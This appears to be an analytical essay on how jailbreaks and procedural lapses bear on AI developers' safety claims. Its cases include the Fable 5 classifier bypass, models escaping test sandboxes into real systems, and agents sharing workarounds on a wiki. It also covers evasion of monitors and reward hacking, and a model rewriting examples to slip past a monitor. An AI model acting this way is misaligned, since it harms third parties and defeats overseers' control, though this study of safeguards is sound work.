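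A model that anyone can download may have no effective safeguard beyond its own refusals. Users can cheaply remove those refusals and disable any separate monitor, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer. If such a model can explain how to make something dangerous, its refusals will not keep that information from a determined user, and it doesn't take a harmless jailbreak to show this.

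### A warning or no information

Some people treat any bypass as a warning about the whole approach. Developers train both refusals and classifiers on examples, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs on which they will fail. OpenAI calls jailbreaks an "endemic issue" for AI models. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, attackers develop more sophisticated methods, and that the field is a long way from solving the problem. Governments may also take a single bypass very seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the US directive against Fable 5 in June 2026 was reportedly a response to one jailbreak, although that jailbreak was in a subject the safeguards were supposed to cover.

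Others think a trivial bypass does not show whether safeguards would fail on the dangerous subjects they protect. Anthropic took this position when a researcher published examples of a supposed bypass of Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that the company said its most important safeguards are separate from the model, and that the answers that really came from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources.

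Davies explains why public impressions of a model's robustness conflict. A company publishes test results showing that a new model is very robust, and within hours people post toxic outputs from it. Both the results and the posts can be accurate, because the tests cover the subjects in which the company has invested and the posts usually involve other subjects.

A determined expert could probably break the safeguards on dangerous subjects too. The evidence for this is the institute's record of breaking them, which doesn't depend on harmless jailbreaks. A harmless jailbreak is uninformative about dangerous requests only if a separate layer guards against those requests. A developer that claims to have such a layer should be able to name it and produce tests of it. The institute found that some recent systems fail against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and if a product relies on refusals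 alone, a harmless bypass is a reason to doubt its protection on every subject.

Even a harmless bypass can count heavily against claims about a developer's testing, especially if the technique had been public for months. In the institute's first comparison, a known attack bypassed even the older model's biology safeguards in ten minutes.

### Which claims a harmless bypass refutes

How far a confirmed limerick counts against a claim depends on what the claim covers:

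- **"The model refuses every request that breaks its rules"** or **"Nobody can jailbreak this chatbot."** The limerick refutes both.
- **"Casual users rarely get past the refusals."** The limerick counts against this to a degree that depends on the number of attempts.
- **"The model's refusals alone keep novices from getting help with chemical weapons."** The limerick weakens this claim, because the safeguard that failed is the only one the claim relies on. It does not refute it, since the technique may not carry over.
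- **"The complete product keeps novices from getting help with chemical weapons."** The limerick barely affects this if a separate, tested classifier covers the subject.

A developer can quickly test the last two claims by trying the posted technique on its own set of dangerous test requests with every safeguard on. Suppose the developer claims that at most 1 in 100 such requests gets through, the rival hypothesis is 1 in 5, and it sends 20 requests. If none gets through, that result is about 70 times as likely under the claim as under the rival. If three get through, that result is about 200 times as likely under the rival, and the developer has learned that the harmless bypass also works on some dangerous requests. Either result applies only to the technique as posted, which somebody may soon improve.

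## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic then withdrew both models for all users. The government acted on a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 that had caused no known harm. Anthropic had published detailed claims about the model's safeguards three days earlier, so each claim can be compared with what the jailbreak achieved.

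### From release to return

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the general public. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

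A week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before releasing them to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Officials later appeared to accuse the company of disregarding the order and releasing the model without explicit approval, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

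On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

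The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reports that a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute received its last reply at 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

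Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

### What the Amazon researchers obtained

The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that they used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but fixed it when the researchers asked for that instead. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several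 manual steps.

Anthropic mentions an exploit demonstration and Moussouris mentions test scripts, but they may be describing the same thing, because checking that a fix works often requires trying the attack it should stop.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

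These comparisons show that the researchers got nothing dangerous, but they don't rule out that the technique could do harm in other cases. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of a model's upper limit, because weaker models can find them too. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. If Fable 5 found them when asked to fix the code, the technique would give attackers something they could not get from Opus 4.8.

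### What Anthropic had claimed about jailbreaks

When it launched the models, Anthropic wrote that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long test report that accompanied the release, has the details:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
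|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a longer attack, but no reliable way to complete one |
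| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's | Five days to adapt an earlier technique | An exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser, and some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of a set of short tasks |

The 1,000 hours come from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8, although CyberScoop reported the hours as testing of Fable 5. Participants also had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after a block. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about Fable 5 than it seems.

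The Amazon finding does not contradict the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because it unlocked only one kind of behaviour. The AI Security Institute's result is a more serious challenge, because its testers needed only hours to get answers to single questions about cyber attacks, which may be all a skilled attacker wants. At launch, Anthropic said that the outside organisations it had engaged had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", which are long jobs the model does by itself. Three days later it said that no tester had found one at all, which is harder to defend. The institute cautions that its times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Still, the system card contained more evidence against the safeguards than the Amazon report did.

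Anthropic also expected its classifiers to hold up "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The AI Security Institute got a forbidden answer within hours, before the model's public release. This refutes the prediction if a single forbidden answer counts as a failure. If only a universal jailbreak for long tasks counts, nobody had refuted it by the time of the suspension.

Anthropic had warned of narrow jailbreaks, and the table shows that it already knew of several. This one took surprisingly little work. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting its technique, while the Amazon researchers reworded a request and did some manual work on the answers. This is still consistent with Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to develop. But Anthropic could meet that aim even if there were many easy, narrow jailbreaks, and an attacker with fifty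 of them could do much of what a universal one allows.

### What Anthropic had claimed about hacking ability

In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, is much more capable. In a test of writing Firefox exploits, it produced a complete exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's conclusion about Fable 5 therefore relied entirely on the classifiers, which are supposed to detect such tasks and route them to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, another set of exploit-writing tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

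Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. The Amazon researchers found a way of asking that the classifiers did not flag. This was an undercutting defeater, because it weakened the inference from "the classifiers notice cyber tasks" to "Fable 5 gives no uplift". A rebutting defeater would have refuted the conclusion, and their finding did not, because what they obtained was also available from Opus 4.8.

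The finding counts most directly against Anthropic's claim about which requests it blocks. The system card says the blocks cover dual-use work, which can serve attack or defence, and Anthropic lists searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests the classifiers block. Anthropic concedes that the technique gave access to one behaviour the safeguards were supposed to block. The Amazon researchers refuted the claim if it meant that Fable 5 never does such work.

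Anthropic replies that the behaviour lay within a "safety margin". It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. This explanation is reasonable, and it fits Anthropic's warning at launch that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. But Anthropic did not specify at launch which blocked requests were in the margin and which were truly dangerous, so outsiders could not tell in advance whether a bypass like Amazon's would count as a failure.

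Many people thought Anthropic had promised much more than it did. On the day of the release, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a model that would be blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable 5 had guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and that somebody had bypassed them within days. Officials who had understood the launch this way would have seen the Amazon report as a refutation.

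### The case for withdrawing the model

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's account in a post on X the day after the suspension. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. In his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks considered any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious. He also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

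There is a good argument for this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep Mythos's abilities from the public. An official who learns of a hole in them does not yet know how far it extends, and may not want to wait for an attacker to find out. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose risks that would prompt a government to intervene with any other technology. The Amazon report left open whether the safeguards were that easy to jailbreak.

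Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that defenders do the same kind of work with other models every day. It warned that withdrawing models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. One official told Axios that they did not consider other models a national security threat because none exceeded the level that Mythos had set. That reasoning exempts today's weaker models, but it would not exempt future models from Anthropic's competitors that exceed that level. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) mentions making sure that nobody can jailbreak Anthropic's models as one option, but adds that perfect resistance may be impossible. If it is, a government that required it could not approve any model at Mythos' level.

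Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and the letter it received did not explain the security concern. A developer can't repair a vulnerability without knowing what it is, but Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique by that evening, so it could have started work on a repair despite its objections to the letter.

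One other explanation for the suspension came from Semafor, which reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. If the group had used the same jailbreak to misuse Fable 5, the potential harm would have been more than hypothetical. If it had reached Mythos 5 by another route, that would have been an access control failure and would not have been evidence about Fable 5's classifiers.

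Critics suspected a political motive for the suspension. Earlier that year, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused contract terms allowing use for "all lawful purposes". Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were behind the suspension, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The government's motive doesn't affect how strongly the Amazon report counts against the safeguards.

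### Katie Moussouris and the argument from defence

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied there had been a bypass. Software maintainers need to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and Fable 5 had helped with that. Luta Security argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

Moussouris believed at the time that no other outside expert had read the report. Anthropic chose to show it to her, which is a reason for some caution, but she said in The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the suspension. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so their letter is good evidence of what defenders need from such models but not of what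 the Amazon researchers found.

She is right about what a useful model should do, but the system card contradicts her about what Anthropic intended. It recommends Opus 4.8 for dual-use security work and describes Fable 5's blocks as covering that work. Fable 5's refusal to review the code was therefore intended. When it then did similar work under another name, the result was useful to defenders, but the block had failed.

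Her argument also has an internal tension. If other models find the same flaws, attackers gain little from Fable 5, but defenders also lose little without it because they can switch to those models. If Fable 5 finds flaws that the others miss, defenders lose something valuable, but attackers could gain from the same technique. Defenders only have to find and fix a flaw, though, while attackers also have to turn it into a working exploit and reach a system that still has it. This is a reason to let a model find and repair flaws and to be stricter about exploits.

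### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a classifier on the behaviour that the Amazon researchers had described. It blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who retries often enough will probably get an answer. The protection therefore also depends on Anthropic's claim that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help. The 99% figure applies to the technique as reported, and an attacker can try other wordings.

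When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 could already find the flaws in the Amazon report, so someone repeating the experiment might get much the same help from it unless its weaker safeguards blocked the request. For those tasks, the repair barely changed the potential harm. It restored the boundary that Anthropic had described, and it would matter more for a flaw that Fable 5 can find but Opus 4.8 cannot.

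The new classifier burdens ordinary programmers. Anthropic admits that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Even a small error rate can affect many people. If one coding request in 100,000 came from an attacker, and a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless request in 200, it would interrupt about 500 harmless requests for each one from an attacker. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations in need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5.

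Anthropic writes that the safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1, cover the same risky dual-use exchanges as before, but that the model will let people look for vulnerabilities in source code. The underlying model was at least as capable at hacking as its predecessor. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained would no longer count as a bypass under the new rule, which supports the view that this behaviour had been in the safety margin. Anthropic has also in effect accepted part of Moussouris's position, although it still restricts other security work.

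### Did the decisions follow harm, potential harm or evidence?

Nobody had disclosed any direct harm, so direct harm cannot explain the suspension. The suspension itself definitely disrupted users, since Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using the model.

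Officials judged the jailbreak by its potential harm, based on what Mythos 5 can do, while Anthropic judged it by what the Amazon researchers had actually obtained. On the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards, a technique is rated "informational" if it yields nothing that weaker models can't provide. The two sides could have narrowed their disagreement by trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. The test need not have taken long, and its result would have been better evidence than either side's description of the report.

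Without that test, the weight of the evidence depends on how often good safeguards fail in this way. Someone who is 90% confident that the safeguards keep Mythos-level hacking from the public might think a finding like Amazon's had a 95% chance of appearing within days if the safeguards are weak and, because narrow jailbreaks are so common, an 80% chance if they are strong. The finding then lowers their confidence only to 88%. An official who starts equally confident but thinks strong safeguards would rarely fail against such a simple rewording might put the second probability at 30%, and would end up at 74%. These invented numbers show how two reasonable people could read the same report and disagree about a pause. The official now sees about a one in four chance that the public can use one of the most capable hacking tools in the world, which could justify taking Fable 5 offline for the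 few days needed to find out.

Including Mythos 5 in the suspension is harder to justify. Anthropic gave it to selected partners with the cyber safeguards already lifted, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards is not new evidence about Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also returned first, with the government approving it for some US organisations four days before lifting the controls on Fable 5. The strength of the jailbreak doesn't explain that order, but it makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model.

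Officials were also judging Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source called the company "overly confident". For these officials, the refusal to withdraw the model was evidence against the claim that Anthropic acts quickly when somebody reports a vulnerability. In the system card, Anthropic had promised only to move quickly if a *public universal* jailbreak appeared, and the Amazon technique was neither public nor universal when officials called. Anthropic kept to its own wording, but a government might reasonably want a broader promise for a model this capable.

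The terms of the return fit this reading. The new classifier dealt with the Amazon technique, but Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. None of these promises was needed to block one technique. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers did not think the Amazon finding had exposed weak safeguards, and better relations were probably a larger part of the settlement than the better classifier.

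### Later bypasses

When the controls ended, Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had yet found a universal one. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks. FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, described earlier, also found that Fable 5's safeguards held.

The universal jailbreak announced in July 2026 and the Amazon report are evidence about different claims. The jailbreak does not make Anthropic's June statement false, because that statement covered only what testers had found by then. It also does not show that the Amazon technique was dangerous, because the later technique may work where the Amazon one would have failed.

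The jailbreak tests Anthropic's aim of making such jailbreaks hard to develop and catching them quickly. Whether Anthropic met that aim depends less on the announcement than on how many hours of expert work the jailbreak took, whether it works on long tasks as well as single questions, and how long it kept working before Anthropic noticed and blocked it. A jailbreak that took a specialist team several weeks and stopped working within a day would be consistent with the aim.

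## Low-harm incidents that exposed failures in safety assurance

The Amazon researchers found a weakness in one model's safeguards. Other incidents reveal faults in how a developer trains, tests or changes its models. These faults often hurt nobody, but they can cast doubt on many conclusions because a developer gets most of its evidence from the same few procedures.

Suppose a developer runs twenty safety evaluations before a release. A spot check of one shows that staff ran it on last month's version of the model. Repeating that evaluation takes an afternoon, and the result may not change. But the safety case also relied on the claim that every evaluation used the release version, so the developer now has to check which version was used in the other nineteen.

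Before the check, the developer was 95% confident that its procedure was sound, in which case about 1 run in 1,000 would use the wrong version. The other 5% was for the possibility that a faulty script picks the wrong version in 1 run out of 5. The developer checked one run and found the wrong version. That result is 200 times as likely if the script is faulty, so confidence in the procedure falls from 95% to about 9%. The expected number of bad runs among the nineteen unchecked runs rises from 0.2 to about 3.5.

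The developer should check the logs of all nineteen. If four of them are bad, a random check of five has about a one in four chance of missing all four. The developer should also find out what else the script does. If the same script chooses the model for the red team, the red team may also have spent its 2,000 hours testing the wrong model.

A jailbreak that defeats one classifier usually weakens a safety case less than faulty testing does. The jailbreak is evidence against the claims about that classifier, and the developer can run tests to see how far the problem extends. If the tests are faulty, the developer has to fix them first.

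Process claims also matter because testing alone cannot establish safety. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it doesn't crash in tests. If an incident shows that an AI developer made these decisions less carefully than it claimed, good test results only partly make up for that.

A broken procedure matters only as much as the conclusions that depend on it. A conclusion may still hold if the developer has separate evidence for it, such as months of monitored use.

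### Training that gave access to a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. During training, a program called reward code scores the model's attempts at tasks, and the model learns to do more of whatever scores well. If the reward code can read the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to prevent this.

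In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. The error gave reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

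The error caused no known harm, but it meant that Anthropic's claim to have kept the chain of thought out of the reward was false. When Anthropic considered which conclusions this weakened, it wrote that the error might plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. That ability matters because Anthropic's conclusion that the model has no hidden dangerous tendencies depends partly on the model being bad at hiding them.

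Anthropic had also measured that ability directly with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without detection. With long chains of thought, the model succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic tested the finished model, so the result includes any effect the error had. The result isn't conclusive, because Anthropic thinks the model can probably recognise these tests, and it cannot rule out that the model did badly on purpose.

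*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes two earlier lapses. A separate technical error had exposed the chain of thought of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. With an older model, Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first technical error, and that a company's safety assessments become untrustworthy if it can't be confident that its development goes to plan.

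Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 samples include at least one faulty sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance is at most about 1%, so finding it would have taken a different kind of check. One check Redwood suggests is changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the score changes. Redwood guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

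Redwood does not think these lapses are typical of Anthropic's safety work. The company's risk report relied little on reading the chain of thought, and Redwood believes Anthropic takes more care with the parts its argument depends on more. That is a good reason not to dismiss the whole report. But Anthropic admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says they reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

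Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently not grading the chain of thought during training. OpenAI then built an automated system to check, and found that it had done so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. This broke a rule that one of its conclusions depended on, so OpenAI tested whether those models' chains of thought had become less informative. It found no clear reduction, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI also let outsiders examine its reasoning, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis.

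### Security tests that reached real systems

Claude's four break-ins during security tests, described earlier, also began with a procedural error. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left internet access open.

The known harm was small. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting damage or of stolen or exposed sensitive information in the first three cases. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in the fourth, the model gained control of another organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. The model had tried to give up on the task eight times, but a second, separate configuration error in the test prevented it from ending the session.

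The way these cases came to light reflects worse on Anthropic than the damage does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began its review after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July 2026. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and announced three cases on 30 July. Two of the three organisations did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

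Two process claims had therefore failed: that the tests were isolated, and that Anthropic would notice if they weren't. The second failure casts doubt on every earlier test whose only evidence of isolation was that nobody had reported a problem.

Anthropic searched well beyond the affected tests, covering 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known cases again and no others that were as severe.

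The search found all four known cases again, which is a useful check on it. A search that caught only half of all such cases would find all four about 6% of the time, but one that caught 80% would do so about 41% of the time, so this search may still have missed a few. Anthropic also knew what the four cases looked like when it designed the search, which made them easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

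An open internet connection may also have affected the test scores, since a model could look for help online or waste effort on the wrong target. The developer needs to check any conclusion about the model's hacking ability that relies on those scores, even if the model did not break into any systems.

Anthropic suspended all cyber tests that might reach the public internet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real web forms and worked around websites' restrictions in tests and internal use, and that in October Anthropic also cut live web access for internal evaluations. This changed the procedure for a whole class of tests, including those run by teams that had not made the mistake.

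### Tens of thousands of incidents under investigation

In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review, several OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These included attempts to get past guardrails, avoid monitors and leave test environments. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

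The total alone is weak evidence because the companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and in some of them testers try to make the model misbehave. Mills cites a set of tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tests to be impossible to solve without leaving the environment, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

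The total also combines failed and successful attempts. A failed attempt is evidence against the claim that the model respects its limits, but supports the claim that the barriers hold. A successful attempt is evidence against both claims, and if nobody at the company notices it, it is also evidence against the claim that the monitoring works. Suppose a company has 20,000 attempts, of which 300 succeeded and 5 went unnoticed for months. Those 5 may deserve more attention than the other 19,995, because the company does not know how many more it has missed.

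Outsiders made at least one large episode public. In early September, a group called Nightingale Collective described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a small German wiki, where they were exchanging answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Muncaster quotes a security specialist, Jacob Krell, who argues that companies need better ways to detect such coordination before they can disclose it. If OpenAI had not noticed the posts before the group did, the episode is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI knows what its agents are doing.

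Some of the incidents caused harm. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. The company paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months.

OpenAI later revised the safety argument as well. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said in November that the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, so the argument now relies on detecting when a model escapes the test environment as well as on isolation.

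### Unauthorised changes to Grok

A procedural failure can also reach the public immediately. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions, or system prompt, of xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok then began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users on X complained.

The false answers were offensive and may have misled people, but no physical injuries were reported. xAI reversed the change and blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company also admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

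This admission refutes the claim that nobody can change Grok's instructions without review. If one person could bypass the review to insert a political message, another could have removed a safety instruction the same way. To find out whether there were other unapproved changes that users didn't notice, xAI would need to compare every version of the prompt that went live with its record of approved changes.

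xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt by themselves. In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, it also promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change. Both measures apply to future changes, and neither tells us about past ones. Publication does make the process claim easier for outsiders to check, although they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

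The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. If the explanation was true both times, whatever xAI did after the first incident did not prevent a recurrence. The second incident is therefore much stronger evidence than the first that xAI's control over the prompt was inadequate.

Grok's instructions caused another dispute in July 2025, but this time xAI had made the change itself. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The dispute is about xAI's judgement and is not evidence that anyone bypassed the review, because a working review can still approve a change that many users dislike.

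### When an error counts in the developer's favour

When a developer finds its own error, that counts against the claim that it makes few errors but supports the claim that it finds the errors it makes. An error that outsiders find counts against both claims.

The difference can be large. Suppose a developer claims to find 80% of its serious procedural errors, and the rival hypothesis is that it finds only 20%. Suppose also that outsiders find half of the errors the developer misses, and nobody finds the rest.

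| | Developer finds 80% | Developer finds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the developer finds | 80 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Errors outsiders find | 10 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Errors nobody finds | 10 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Share of known errors that the developer found | 89% | 33% |

When an error becomes known, the developer is about 2.7 times as likely to have found it if the claim is true as if the claim is false. Starting from 50% confidence in the claim, one error found by the developer raises confidence to 73%, and one found by outsiders lowers it to 14%. This assumes that the developer publishes every error it finds. A developer that hides some will seem worse at finding errors than it is, though hiding them is itself a reason to trust it less.

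By this standard, OpenAI's discovery that it had graded the chain of thought is fairly good evidence that its checks work, because a system it built to look for the problem found it. The Grok change is evidence against xAI's monitoring, since users saw the effects in public. Anthropic's break-ins fall in between. Its staff found all four, but only after another company's disclosure gave them a reason to look, and they found the last one while preparing material for an outside reviewer.

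How much an error undermines safety claims also depends on when someone catches it. The process has worked if a reviewer notices the wrong model version before anyone uses the result, even though an earlier step failed, but if the reviewer notices after three releases, the developer has made three decisions on bad evidence. Anthropic's 8% error affected three models, so its eventual disclosure is better evidence of the company's honesty than of its speed.

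A developer can test its checks by planting errors instead of waiting for real ones. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to meet the threshold for a severe problem. When Mythos Preview repeatedly rewrote detectable examples, using the monitor's reasoning as a guide, about 40% of the examples it worked on fell below that threshold. A developer could similarly test its evaluation procedure by secretly labelling a few runs with the wrong model version and seeing whether anyone notices.

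### Isolated lapses and patterns

A company that runs millions of tests will misconfigure some of them. Comparing companies by the number of errors they disclose is unfair, because the one that looks hardest will find the most. If every disclosure damages a company's reputation, its managers have a reason to stop looking. Redwood criticises Anthropic but also thanks it for reporting the errors and encourages it to continue.

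This objection is right about counts, but a reviewer can ask about more than the count:

| | Points to an isolated lapse | Points to a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **History** | Nothing similar has happened before. | The same kind of error returns after a repair. |
| **Rate** | The number is within a limit set beforehand. | The number is above the limit, or nobody knows how many runs there were. |
| **Cause** | One person made a slip in one place. | Many teams lack the same check. |
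| **Duration** | Routine checks found it within days. | It lasted through several releases. |

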